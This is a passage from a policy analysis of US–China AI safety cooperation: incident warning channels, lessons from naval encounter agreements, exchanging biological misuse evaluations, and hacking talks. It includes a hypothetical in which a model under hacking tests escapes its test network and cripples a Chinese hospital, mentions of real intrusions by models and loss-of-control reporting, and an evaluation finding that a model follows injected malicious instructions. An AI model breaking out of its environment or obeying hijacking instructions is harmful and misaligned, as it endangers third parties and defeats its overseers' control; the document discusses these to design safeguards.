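Godek and Elmgren's separate proposal, *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, is more helpful on what should follow an alert. It would have the two sides consult after each incident and review what happened, as part of a standing dialogue modelled partly on the two militaries' maritime consultations.

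Some Americans worry that Beijing would demand concessions in return for taking part. Elmgren and Koh reply that neither side can use the channel as leverage if both fear the same accidents, and they see signs of this shared fear. China's 2025 emergency response plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. In the United States, the limited release of Anthropic's powerful Mythos model seems to have pushed the Trump administration towards closer oversight. Their argument is convincing about setting up a channel, which Beijing has since agreed to do, but less so about keeping it open. In 2022 China let a line lapse to show displeasure, even though both countries had an interest in avoiding a war.

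Xiao would start smaller, with designated emergency contacts in the relevant agencies. This could require little more than names, phone numbers and a promise to answer. The two governments could exchange these at a single meeting, without first agreeing on what counts as an incident.

### What should trigger a warning

The threshold for issuing a warning has to be high enough to keep trivial incidents from crowding the channel, but low enough that the channel is used when one government most needs an explanation from the other.

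The threshold in Elmgren and Koh's definition seems too high for the important purpose of preventing diplomatic crises. The intrusion into the Australian service didn't call for an urgent large-scale response, and the other incidents of 2026 probably didn't either. But any of them could have caused a diplomatic crisis if the victim had been a Chinese ministry.

*Incident reporting*, a short policy proposal, sets numerical thresholds instead. Governments would have 48 hours to report any AI incident that kills or seriously harms more than one person, costs more than $200,000, or seriously breaches or disrupts critical infrastructure for over an hour. The financial threshold is far too low for two economies of this size, where one faulty trading program could lose that much in seconds. The 48-hour deadline is also no improvement on the defence link.

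To prevent misunderstandings, it would be better for each government to send a notice whenever it learns that a model from its country has entered a system in the other country without permission, regardless of the damage. Judging by 2026, that would mean a handful of messages a year. A damage threshold could still apply to events that begin at home and might spread, such as the theft of a powerful model.

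Each government can only warn the other about incidents it knows of. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* notes that California requires companies to report critical safety incidents, including loss of control and the theft of a model's weights (its trained parameters). New York's law allows about 72 hours for reporting, and China's rules call for rapid reporting of serious incidents. Because the two American laws are state laws, reports made under them won't necessarily reach Washington quickly. Elmgren and Koh accept that reporting within both countries is underdeveloped, but would start work on the channel anyway because waiting for mature systems could take too long.

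### A hypothetical case: a hospital on a Saturday

Suppose an American company is testing a new model's hacking skills on what it believes is a sealed, simulated network, but a setup error lets the model reach the internet. It is 6 p.m. on Friday in California and 10 a.m. on Saturday in Beijing.

| Beijing time | What happens | What the American side knows | What the Chinese side knows |
|---|---|---|---|
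| 10:00 | The model enters the network of a hospital in eastern China | Nothing; the company thinks the test is going normally | Nothing |
| 12:00 | Doctors lose access to patient records, and ambulances go elsewhere | Nothing | The hospital knows that its computers have failed, but not why |
| 14:00 | Technicians find an intruder and alert Beijing | Nothing | The intruder is using rented servers in the United States |
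| 16:00 | A company engineer notices the outside traffic and stops the model | The company knows that the model got out, but not where it went | The intruder has gone quiet |
| 19:00 | The company identifies the hospital and calls CAISI | The company and CAISI know who the victim is, but not how bad the damage is | Officials are asking other hospitals whether they have had intruders too |
| 22:00 | Washington is ready to send a notice | Senior officials know the outline | Senior officials suspect an attack |

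For seven hours, from noon until the company calls CAISI, the Chinese side knows more than the American government, which could not have sent a warning however good its intentions. By 10 p.m. in Beijing it is 9 a.m. on Saturday in Washington. A first notice could read:

> An AI model that a US company was testing entered a computer network in China at about 10:00 Beijing time today. We believe the network belongs to a hospital. No part of the US government ordered this or knew of it at the time. The company stopped the model at 16:00. We attach the internet addresses the model used. We do not yet know whether it changed or copied any data, or left any software behind. A technical officer is available now, and we will write again within four hours.

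The most useful parts of the message are the addresses and the time the model stopped, because Chinese investigators can check both against the hospital's records. A match would show that the sender knew which intrusion it was describing, and would help the hospital look for anything the model had left behind. It wouldn't prove that the intrusion was an accident, since a government could attack on purpose and then send the same message.

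Each side would withhold much of what it knew. The company wouldn't want to reveal what its unreleased model can do. American officials might hesitate to explain how the model got in, especially if it had found a previously unknown flaw, and they wouldn't say whether US intelligence had already noticed the trouble at the hospital. China would be unlikely to explain how its investigators had traced the intruder, which other networks had problems, or whether the hospital shared a network with a military clinic.

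Some of this secrecy would do harm. The hospital can't be sure of keeping the next intruder out until it knows how this one got in, and the company can't work out everything its model did without the hospital's records. The two technical officers would probably have to trade a description of the flaw for part of those records. That would be easier if they had spoken before, which is a good reason for the routine exchanges Elmgren and Koh recommend.

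Suppose instead that no notice arrives. A call over the defence link would take 48 hours to arrange, so one requested at 10 p.m. on Saturday would take place late on Monday. Until then, Chinese officials would know that a skilled intruder had crippled a hospital, that the trail led to American servers, and that the attack had stopped at 4 p.m., before anyone could catch the intruder. They could conclude that the attacker had finished, or was hiding and waiting. If they later learned that the company had known since 4 p.m., the delay would look like a cover-up, even if its staff had spent the time checking facts and consulting lawyers. By then, Beijing might have cut off American companies' services or broken into an American network in return.

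A channel could make silence about an incident less likely but also more dangerous, because silence would look deliberate once a government could no longer attribute it to the lack of anyone to call. Washington and Beijing would therefore need their own companies to report within an hour or two of discovering that a model has escaped its test environment. If a company discovered an escape on Saturday afternoon Beijing time, New York's 72-hour reporting deadline would give it until Tuesday afternoon.

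## Lessons from the agreements on encounters at sea and in the air

After one country has warned the other about an AI incident and the affected systems are working again, officials in both countries still have to establish what went wrong and fix the cause. Navies have done this for half a century, so people who design AI talks often use naval agreements as a template.

The relevant agreements are the US–Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, the US–China Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, and two US–China memoranda of 2014. The US–Soviet agreement appears to have changed how crews behaved, while the US–China agreements have mostly kept officers talking, and only when relations were good enough.

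### What the agreements require

In the late 1960s, American and Soviet warships bumped into each other, and aircraft from both sides made threatening passes. Washington proposed talks in 1968, and Moscow accepted in 1970. Smith writes in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet* that the negotiators needed only two nine-day sessions because naval staffs treated the subject as a practical one and kept it away from political attention.

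The resulting rules are about seamanship. According to the Federation of American Scientists, ships watching the other navy must keep a safe distance, crews must not simulate attacks or shine lights at the other side's bridge, and pilots must not perform aerobatics over ships. The European Leadership Network's *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro Atlantic Area Annex* (2016) quotes rules requiring a ship to signal before it begins launching aircraft and each navy to broadcast warnings to mariners "no less than 3 to 5 days in advance" of dangerous activity. The agreement does not limit the size or weapons of either fleet.

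The 1972 US–Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement sets no minimum distance between ships or aircraft. The Soviets wanted one and the US Navy refused, so the two sides signed without it. They still disagreed about a minimum distance 45 years later, according to the U.S. Naval Institute.

The *Agreement on Establishing a Consultation Mechanism to Strengthen Military Maritime Safety* (U.S. Department of Defense, 1998), between the US and Chinese defence ministries, commits the two militaries only to meet and discuss safety. It contains no rules for crews.

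According to U.S. Indo-Pacific Command, China resisted anything closer to the US–Soviet model for years because it would imply that the two countries were adversaries. Some Americans disliked the idea too. *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* called it a "recipe for disaster", partly because it would raise the stature of China's navy. In August 2014 a Chinese fighter flew within nine metres of a US Navy plane, by the American account in The Japan Times (2015). According to The National Interest's *MOUs*, the near miss made Washington more eager for results before that November's Asia-Pacific summit. The two defence ministries signed both memoranda in early November.

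The U.S. Department of Defense's *Memorandum of Understanding on Notification of Major Military Activities* (2014) has two annexes, which cover briefings on policy documents, such as defence white papers, and invitations to watch exercises. Despite the memorandum's title, neither annex requires either country to announce an exercise or a missile launch, and the whole arrangement is voluntary.

The other memorandum, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Rules of Behavior for Safety of Air and Maritime Encounters* (2014), does deal with crews. It builds on the international collision regulations, which both countries had already accepted. Ten months later, the two sides added an annex on encounters between aircraft, the Department's *Rules of Behavior for Safety of Air and Maritime Encounters (Supplement)* (2015). Under the annex, pilots should keep a secure distance, communicate clearly and avoid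 "uncivil language or unfriendly physical gestures", according to The Himalayan Times' *China, US stress good manners in avoiding aerial incidents*.

| | Incidents at Sea, 1972 | Maritime consultations, 1998 | Notification memorandum, 2014 | Encounters memorandum, 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Follow rules of conduct at sea and in the air | Meet and discuss safety | Share policy documents and invite observers, voluntarily | Follow rules of conduct at sea and in the air |
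| Who meets | Naval delegations | Delegations under an admiral or general, with expert working groups | Colonels or civilian equivalents | Officers at the maritime consultations |
| How often | Yearly | Yearly, for two or three days, with alternating hosts | Yearly, just before the two ministries' policy talks | At the maritime consultations |
| After an incident | Naval attachés pass on the details, and the yearly review discusses them | The two sides may agree to hold a special meeting | They may agree to consult | Officers review how well both sides have followed the rules |

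### Whether crews behaved differently

The best evidence that such an agreement can work comes from 1980. That spring, a few months after Soviet forces invaded Afghanistan, the US Navy sent the landing ship *Harlan County* to watch Soviet exercises in the Barents Sea. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) describes how the United States then accused Soviet ships and aircraft of six violations in eight days. Two more incidents followed that month, and the head of the US Navy considered postponing the yearly review, due in Moscow on 12 May. A Pentagon legal adviser, M. J. Cifrino, objected that the review was the place to seek redress for violations, and that postponing it might let Moscow claim that the United States had breached the agreement and would have to renegotiate it.

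The Americans attended but declined the more extravagant dinners and outings. Their Soviet counterparts kept pointing out that it was not the Soviet navy that had invaded Afghanistan.

John Lehman, the US Navy secretary, said in 1983 that when the Americans noticed a pattern of harassment, they raised it at the next yearly meeting "and those practices stopped". He also said that the US Navy changed its procedures after the Soviets complained about how American pilots approached Soviet bombers. In 1985 he said that incidents were far less frequent than in the 1960s and early 1970s. Lehman was not a neutral judge, and US–Soviet relations had changed in other ways since the 1960s. But his report that the US Navy changed its own procedures is harder to dismiss as a boast.

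The effect did not last on its own. In February 2017 a Russian attack aircraft flew within 200 yards of the destroyer USS *Porter* in the Black Sea at more than 500 knots. The two navies held their review that July, and in November another Russian jet came within 50 feet of an American patrol plane.

The US–China record is worse. Three years after the 1998 agreement, the collision near Hainan wrecked both the American and the Chinese plane and killed the Chinese pilot, according to The Diplomat's *No More Dangerous Intercepts for US, China Miltary Aircraft?* (2015). The two sides did not hold their third annual meeting until April 2002, a year after the crash, according to the Office of International Information Programs (2002).

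The rules of 2014 and 2015 did not prevent a sharp rise in risky intercepts. In October 2023 the Pentagon said it had counted more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in two years, more than in the previous decade. Including intercepts of allied and partner aircraft, the total was nearly 300, according to BNN Bloomberg (2023). China's embassy accused the United States of spreading disinformation. In one case, according to a Pentagon description published in Flying, a Chinese fighter came within 40 feet and its pilot answered an American radio call with an expletive, despite the rule on courtesy.

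These figures come from one side, and they do not show how many reconnaissance flights the United States was making. The count begins in autumn 2021, almost a year before China suspended the maritime consultations in August 2022 over Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. According to KTVZ's *China’s unsafe interceptions of US military aircraft have dropped off*, the intercepts dropped off after late October 2023, around the time Biden and Xi met in California. The consultations did not resume until 2024. The risky flying therefore began while the talks were still under way and eased before they restarted, which suggests that Beijing's political decisions drove both.

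The Pentagon also saw the intercepts as deliberate, calling them a "centralized and concerted campaign" to coerce a change in American operations, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *‘Lives Are at Risk’*. If that is right, better rules would not have helped much, because the pilots were flying close on orders. The defence analyst Michael O'Hanlon made a similar point in MarineLink about a related code for naval encounters, which he said was designed only to avert accidents caused by reckless or overly assertive captains.

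The improvement continued after 2023, at least for US forces. The U.S. Department of Defense later reported fewer risky intercepts of US aircraft than in the previous two years, but said that unsafe manoeuvres near allied forces continued.

*The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* offers one reason why the Soviet case went better. Both Cold War navies sailed the world's oceans and wanted the same freedom to do so, whereas the United States and China interpret the law of the sea in opposing ways. The May 2026 maritime consultations in Hawaii show that this dispute continues. The Chinese military's statement, as reported by CGTN (2026), described candid and constructive exchanges on safety, then warned that China firmly opposes "close-in reconnaissance" directed at it. The Americans regard those flights as lawful, so the two militaries can discuss how their pilots should fly when they meet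 but not whether the American plane should be there. U.S. Indo-Pacific Command acknowledges this limit, describing the talks as "not designed to resolve areas of disagreement".

The consultations do give officers a place to go over the details of an encounter, and both militaries evidently still find them useful after 28 years. But anyone proposing an AI version should expect it to give the two sides a place to talk, and should not count on it to change their behaviour.

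### Godek and Elmgren's proposal

Godek and Elmgren would set up a standing body called the US–China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue. They take from the maritime consultations the lesson that Washington and Beijing can keep such talks going when meetings are regular, the scope stays narrow and both sides see some practical or strategic value in attending. Their dialogue would have four functions:

- **Definitions.** The two sides would agree on what counts as an AI risk or incident and sort incidents into types.
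- **Routine information.** They would regularly tell each other about risks, incidents and their own domestic rules.
- **Notification.** They would set the procedures for warning each other of an incident.
- **Review.** They would consult after an incident and go over what happened.

The September agreement between Trump and Xi promises a channel, which covers part of the third function. The other three functions would make that channel more useful. Without a review, for example, the same kind of accident could happen again the next month.

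A coordinating group under representatives appointed by each government would oversee several subgroups. These would bring together technical officials, company representatives and cybersecurity specialists, and would cover both military and civilian matters. Existing defence channels, including the maritime consultations, would handle AI in physical weapons, such as a drone that misreads an approaching ship. The two governments would introduce the structure in phases.

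The most important change from the naval model is including companies, and it is the right one because they hold most of the evidence. Discussing drones in the existing defence talks also makes sense, because the officers there already know the rules for encounters.

The weakness of a coordinating group with several subgroups is its size. Godek and Elmgren compare its leadership to that of the Strategic and Economic Dialogue, the large yearly meetings of the Obama years, which covered everything from currency to climate. The group's agenda could become just as broad, and narrow scope is one of Godek and Elmgren's own conditions for success. The 1998 agreement started smaller, with one yearly meeting and working groups only on topics that both delegations had agreed to study. An AI version could start with a single subgroup on models that have got into other people's systems, and add others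 if it works.

### Where the analogy fails

In a near miss at sea, a Chinese captain would see an American warship with a number on its hull, film it and report it by the evening. Investigators of the hospital intrusion, by contrast, have only the address of a rented server, and they may never learn which model was involved unless its developer tells them.

Even navies struggle to keep track of what their own crews do. In March 2022, the U.S. Navy told commanders in its *Update to Navy-Wide OPTASK Visual Information* (2022) that they were under-reporting violations of the 1972 agreement, which they were supposed to report within 15 days. The incomplete records weakened the American position at the yearly review. A review of AI incidents would begin with far larger gaps in its records.

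Warships also belong to governments. When Lehman's officers complained about a practice, the admirals across the table could order captains to stop. They understood the problem and had the authority to fix it, so the gap between expertise and authority that troubles the AI Dialogue hardly arose. An American official who promises that laboratories will test their models more carefully depends on companies he does not command. The naval agreements offer little guidance on private actors. In 1973 Washington and Moscow extended their agreement to non-military ships, but only by promising that their navies would not simulate attacks on those ships. The agreement did not cover how merchant captains behaved.

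The copying of AI models is even harder to fit into the analogy with naval encounters. After a collision, a navy can retrain the crew and repair the ship. If an open-weight model turns out to have a dangerous flaw, its developer can fix the next version, but thousands of copies of the old one may be running on computers the developer can't reach, including some in third countries. Even if a review between the two governments established the cause, there could be no one able to remove the flaw from those copies.

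The cases also differ in who gets hurt. Near Hainan, both planes were at risk, so each side had a reason to want safer flying. In the hospital case, all the damage is in China. Every model in the 2026 intrusions described earlier was American, so a review held this winter would mostly involve Americans explaining their own companies' mistakes. US officials might soon tire of that unless Chinese officials brought cases too. But a Chinese official who admitted that a model had escaped would give Bessent an example for his warnings about "dangerous" Chinese AI.

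Another reason for doubt is that the naval model had not spread to cyberspace, the field closest to AI. In December 2024, 26 years after the maritime agreement, the Pentagon's Ely Ratner said the two countries were still not having the talks they needed on reducing risk in space and cyberspace (Defense One, 2024).

The agreements fit military drones much better, because these are state-run and usually visible. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* describes a project to draft encounter rules for uncrewed ships and aircraft over the next 5 to 15 years. Some of the old rules would need rewriting. The 1972 agreement requires aircraft commanders to use the greatest caution when approaching the other side, which means little if the aircraft has no commander on board. A new rule might require each government to name an officer who is responsible for a drone's conduct and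 able to recall it.

### What carries over

The narrow scope of the naval agreements also suits AI. American and Soviet officers never agreed on a minimum distance, but they could still discuss a specific aircraft's pass over a ship. Similarly, American and Chinese officials could review a case in which an AI agent broke into a hospital's computer systems without first agreeing on a definition of frontier AI or on who should be allowed to release model weights. They would need to keep chip controls off the agenda, as the naval officers in Moscow did with Afghanistan.

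The confidentiality rule in the 1998 agreement is also worth copying. The two sides keep the details of their talks private and release only a summary they have both approved. An American company would be more willing to explain how its model got out if Chinese officials had promised not to publish the explanation.

The 2014 notification memorandum has a useful routine for preparing the yearly meeting. At least two weeks beforehand, the two sides exchange papers listing the notices each has sent since the previous meeting. For AI, each government could list the cases in which a model from its country had entered a system in the other, with the date, the victim and what the developer had changed since. The other government would compare the list with its own records. The two sides would first discuss any case that only one of them had recorded.

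In the hospital case, the American paper might explain that the company had relied on a software setting to isolate its test network, and now physically disconnects the network before any hacking test. Chinese officials could ask whether other American laboratories had done the same. They could also check their own laboratories for the same mistake, which would be worthwhile whether or not they believed the American explanation.

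Fixed dates matter most after something has gone wrong, because that is when politicians most want to cancel. Cifrino argued in 1980 that a violation is a reason to hold the review, but in 2022 China called off its talks over a political dispute. The founding document of an AI dialogue could at least state that a serious incident brings the next meeting forward, for example to within 30 days. Either government could still refuse to attend, but it would then be refusing to discuss an accident it might have caused.

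## Exchanging tests for biological misuse

Testing a model before release might prevent some of the accidents that warnings and reviews address only afterward. Bessent said in November that he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for such testing. Some proposals start with biology, where a misuse evaluation measures how much a model would help someone do serious harm with a pathogen or toxin.

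### How a biological misuse evaluation works

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists three main methods: automated tests, red-teaming by experts, and uplift trials, which compare people who have a model with people who don't.

An automated test usually consists of questions that specialists write and a program grades, so it is easy to repeat on each new model. On one test of virology, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 scored 38.6%, against a human average of 22.6%, according to an American think-tank report translated by the Chinese magazine 文化纵横 (2026). The score indicates the model's knowledge of virology, but an attacker would also have to ask the right questions, recognise wrong answers and do the physical work.

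In red-teaming, specialists play the attacker and try to get useful help from the model. This comes closer to real misuse, but the result depends heavily on who the specialists are and how long they spend.

Uplift trials directly measure how much AI models help people. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) describes the largest public trial conducted in a laboratory. The researchers randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. One group could use the internet but no AI models, while the other could also use leading American models without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Over eight weeks, both groups attempted tasks that stood in for a more dangerous procedure.

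Of the people with AI, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without, though the AI group tended to get further through the intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues later pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4. The range of uncertainty was 0.74 to 2.62, so the models may have helped a fair amount or slightly hindered.

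The benefit of AI models was much clearer for work done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices up to 13 hours for biology problems that needed no laboratory. Those with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices weren't making full use of the models' abilities.

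The usual explanation for the gap between results on screen and in the laboratory is tacit knowledge, the hands-on skill that people learn only through practice. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the laboratory trial's transcripts and notebooks and found another cause, which is that the models often gave bad advice. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as making the right choice at one planning step, but only 29 of them went on to use a plan that could have worked, and 12 of those 29 succeeded. Models released in 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes, so the reassuring result from 2025 may already be out of date.

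The results of even a good trial apply only to the kind of people who took part. People with some university training in biology may gain more than novices because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026). No trial can recruit a patient, well-funded group that intends to kill people.

Whether a model passes can also depend on what it is compared with. The developer of a model called Beam ran a small trial, published in November 2026, that compared Beam with Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, to learn how much danger Beam would add to what people could already get elsewhere. The trial produced no statistically significant result (*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026)). Under this approach, a model can pass because a company in another country has released something just as helpful, so each government has a reason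 to understand the other's tests.

### What each side already has

Since April 2024, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after the US nuclear stockpile, has worked with the national laboratories to test Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks in a Top Secret setting, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. NNSA and Anthropic also developed classifiers, programs that recognise dangerous nuclear requests. Other developers are learning the method through the Frontier Model Forum. This is a useful precedent because many companies can use the defence without seeing the secret tests behind it. But sharing between rival governments is much harder than sharing among companies in an industry body.

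For biological and chemical risks, CAISI leads a group called TRAINS that draws on several departments, including Defense, Energy and Homeland Security. It has not disclosed which benchmarks it will use, according to *US to evaluate upcoming models*.

CAISI's published evaluations of Chinese models contain less biology than one might expect. In May, CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the best American models. The model scored 90% on a set of graduate-level science questions, against 96% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but those questions don't test misuse.

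For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026), CAISI put a private set of sensitive biological questions to the model. GLM-5.2 answered more often and in more detail than the American models did, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI measured compliance and detail but not accuracy, so a model that readily gave detailed but wrong answers would still have looked dangerous.

The Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI runs a platform that monitors 15 developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Biological and chemical risks are two of the four subjects it covers, according to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*.

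DeepSeek also commissioned an outside evaluation of a later version of its V4 Pro model but had no power to revise or veto the findings. In Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), the model beat human baselines on selected biological tests, and the evaluators thought it might lower the knowledge barrier for some work with both peaceful and harmful uses. Its dangerous capabilities were below those of the strongest open and closed models. Adding guardrails improved its resistance to deliberate attacks by 18.2 to 47.3 points out of 100, depending on the type of risk, with the largest gain in biology.

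That last result complicates CAISI's comparison. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it without extra guardrails, as anyone with a copy could. It tested the American models with their guardrails on, as the public gets them. Both choices are reasonable, but if guardrails matter as much for GLM-5.2 as for DeepSeek's model, CAISI would have found a smaller gap had it tested GLM-5.2 with guardrails too. Experts from the two countries could probably settle how much smaller in an afternoon.

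Chinese researchers test American models too. *敲响警钟* ("Sounding the alarm") (沈, 2026) reports that the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and Peking University evaluated 11 commercial models for biological risk, including some from OpenAI and Anthropic.

Chinese developers publish very few safety test results. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), the research firm SemiAnalysis found published results for only 31 of the 857 models that nine Chinese companies had released since 2021, and only nine of those 31 had results by launch. The companies may have run other tests privately. Uplift trials were rare everywhere until recently. In July 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) credited only Anthropic, among seven American, British and Chinese developers, with running such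 a trial.

### Why CAISI's reports look political in China

When CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek in 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented it as a study of "American vs. adversary AI" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted", according to NIST, CAISI's parent agency. The evaluation covered both security and politics. DeepSeek's most secure model was 12 times as likely as American models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert it from a user's task. The DeepSeek models also gave four times as many inaccurate and misleading answers to politically sensitive questions as American models did, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). A later evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking included a "CCP alignment score", which measured how far a model's answers matched Chinese Communist Party talking points (NIST).

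To a reader in Beijing, this looks like the department that restricts chip sales to China giving low marks to Chinese products while its head warns customers against them. Some Americans want to connect testing with restrictions. The Center for a New American Security report that 文化纵横 translated recommends that the Commerce Department publish a security assessment within 72 hours of a major model release, and that allies act together against the spread of Chinese AI. The magazine's editors told readers that such "security threats" ultimately serve to lobby for suppressing China.

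Some Chinese experts also resent the United States setting the terms. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* reports that they ask why a country with no basic federal framework for regulating AI keeps casting itself as the leader on AI safety.

The suspicion that CAISI's evaluations are propaganda is understandable but not entirely fair. CAISI committed to a set of tests before it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro. Its report on GLM-5.2 contains no political score and describes the model as probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. A former State Department official complained in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but that the findings then went nowhere inside the government. Officials running a propaganda campaign would probably have used those findings.

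American politics also limits what CAISI can promise. Asia Society notes that officials reportedly told it in June 2026 to pause publishing its evaluations, although the GLM-5.2 report is dated 8 July. A Chinese tester who agreed to swap results with CAISI couldn't be sure that the White House would let CAISI send any.

### A ladder of exchange

The two governments could share a little or a lot. The table sets out six levels of exchange and what each would reveal.

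| What they exchange | About safety | About model capability | About how to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk categories | Which dangers the other side tests for | Almost nothing | Almost nothing, if the categories are broad |
| Test methods | How testers choose participants, comparisons and graders | Little directly, though a good test can help a developer improve a model | Little without the questions and grading guides, a lot with them |
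| Thresholds | What result would lead to stronger safeguards or a delay | Roughly where the other side thinks danger begins | Which skills experts see as the real obstacles, if the threshold is detailed |
| Summary results | Whether a particular model raised concern | How it compares with other models | Which model an attacker should choose |
| Full results | Whether the test was sound and where safeguards failed | Detailed strengths and weaknesses | Which requests worked and what the model answered |
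| Joint testing | Whether two teams get the same result | Whatever their access to the model allows | Potentially everything the testers see |

Jeffrey Ding of George Washington University notes in The Economist's *MAD problem* (2026) that data for monitoring AI safety is hard to distinguish from information that matters for developing AI. This difficulty affects most of these levels. For example, *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes an OpenAI test of whether a model can invent new methods in computational biology. OpenAI uses it to look for abilities that might open up dangerous research nobody had anticipated. But a developer could also use such a test to train a better scientific model, and a list of the problems a model failed would show its developer what to fix.

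The Economist describes one way around this, in which the two countries agree on how to test models and keep the results to themselves. That would protect information about capability, but it isn't enough in biology, where the method can be more dangerous than the result. A terrorist would learn very little from an announcement that a model passed, whereas the questions and grading guide from an uplift trial could show which parts of a plan matter and how to get them right. The two countries should therefore withhold the questions and grading guide and exchange only details of the trial's design, such as who takes part, how long they have, what the comparison group may use and whether graders know who had AI.

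If the two countries exchanged summary results, the United States would give away more than China. CAISI can download and test a Chinese open-weight model, so a Chinese summary would tell it little about capability that it couldn't find out itself. Chinese testers can't do the same with a closed American model, least of all an unreleased one. Still, some people in China fear that sharing safety data is a ruse to take the country's technical secrets, according to The Economist's article.

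Governments can share thresholds fairly safely if they state them in words. Anthropic strengthened its safeguards for Claude Opus 4 when it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training develop biological weapons. Readers learn from this threshold when the company acts, but not how to make a weapon.

The US and Chinese governments would need to understand each other's test methods before a shared threshold would be very useful, because results are hard to interpret without them. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes a trial with 527 red teams that covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The help from AI was below the threshold overall, and biology was the least concerning field. Zhang and colleagues measured a 4.16-fold gain, but the two studies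 used different tasks and measures of success, so their results do not necessarily conflict.

Joint testing has a precedent, though only between allies. In July, Britain's AI Security Institute and America's CAISI tested Kimi K3's hacking abilities together (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). American and Chinese testers could start with harmless tasks on an old open-weight model that both sides know well. They could then find out whether their methods give the same results without either side having to reveal a secret model.

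### Whether biology is the easiest place to start

Asia Society suggests that chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks may be the "most tractable early agenda" for technical exchange, because neither government wants these capabilities to spread. China's AI Safety Governance Framework lists misuse in the nuclear, biological and chemical fields. Both countries have joined the treaty that bans biological weapons, so neither openly claims a right to build them. By contrast, each government accuses the other of hacking.

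MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, point out that Washington and Moscow worked together during the Cold War on techniques for checking arms agreements. They think the United States and China could similarly exchange the best ways to red-team models for biological and chemical risks.

Secrecy is an obstacle. The nuclear tests are Top Secret, and an executive order of June 2026 set up a classified benchmark for advanced hacking abilities. If officials treat biology the same way, an American delegation might not be free to say what result would worry it. Secrecy matters less for a first exchange, because much of the best work on biology is already public. The two sides could begin by discussing, in general terms, the design of Hong and colleagues' trial and the problems Rodriguez and colleagues found in the models' advice.

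Dual-use information is harder to deal with. In September 2026, Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons. It did not name their countries or institutions, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. In Gounder's *Anthropic report* (2026), the biodefence scholar Gregory Koblentz cautions that nobody can tell from these cases whether the research had any link to a state weapons programme. The same work can serve medicine, defence or attack. If officials from China or the US asked for the hardest questions in the other country's test, their counterparts could not be sure how the questions would be used.

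Some American officials have long argued that the virus that causes COVID-19 escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan. Beijing rejects this and has pointed to American laboratories in return. The dispute still shapes how some American specialists see China. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory put a report on the origins of COVID-19 on the reading list for a 2026 biosecurity workshop, in a session about threats from state adversaries (LLNL 2026). One reading list is weak evidence, but Livermore is an NNSA laboratory, and a US delegation might well want experts from there. Chinese officials, in turn, may expect any talks about pathogens to turn to the origins of COVID-19.

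The best chance of avoiding that is to keep the agenda on the models. Testers can discuss how to run a fair trial, or how to tell whether a model is refusing a question or doesn't know the answer, without asking what either country's laboratories are working on. This would be a parallel measure that excludes the test questions, the models' answers and any request to visit a laboratory.

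## Cooperation on AI-enabled hacking between states that accuse each other of it

The United States and China both hack foreign networks, and each accuses the other of breaking into civilian infrastructure. This makes it harder for them to cooperate on hacking than on biology. But concern about hacking also did more than any other issue to bring the two governments back to official talks on AI.

### How Claude Mythos restarted the talks

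On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos, had found previously unknown software flaws, and that it would not release the model to the public. MacCarthy and Schonander call this the turning point in the effort to restart talks. Just before the Beijing summit, Singer (2026) wrote in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had uncovered flaws that experts had missed for decades. Bessent had already warned that attackers could use AI against American banks at scale. Chow (2026) writes in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that high-level concern grew in China too.

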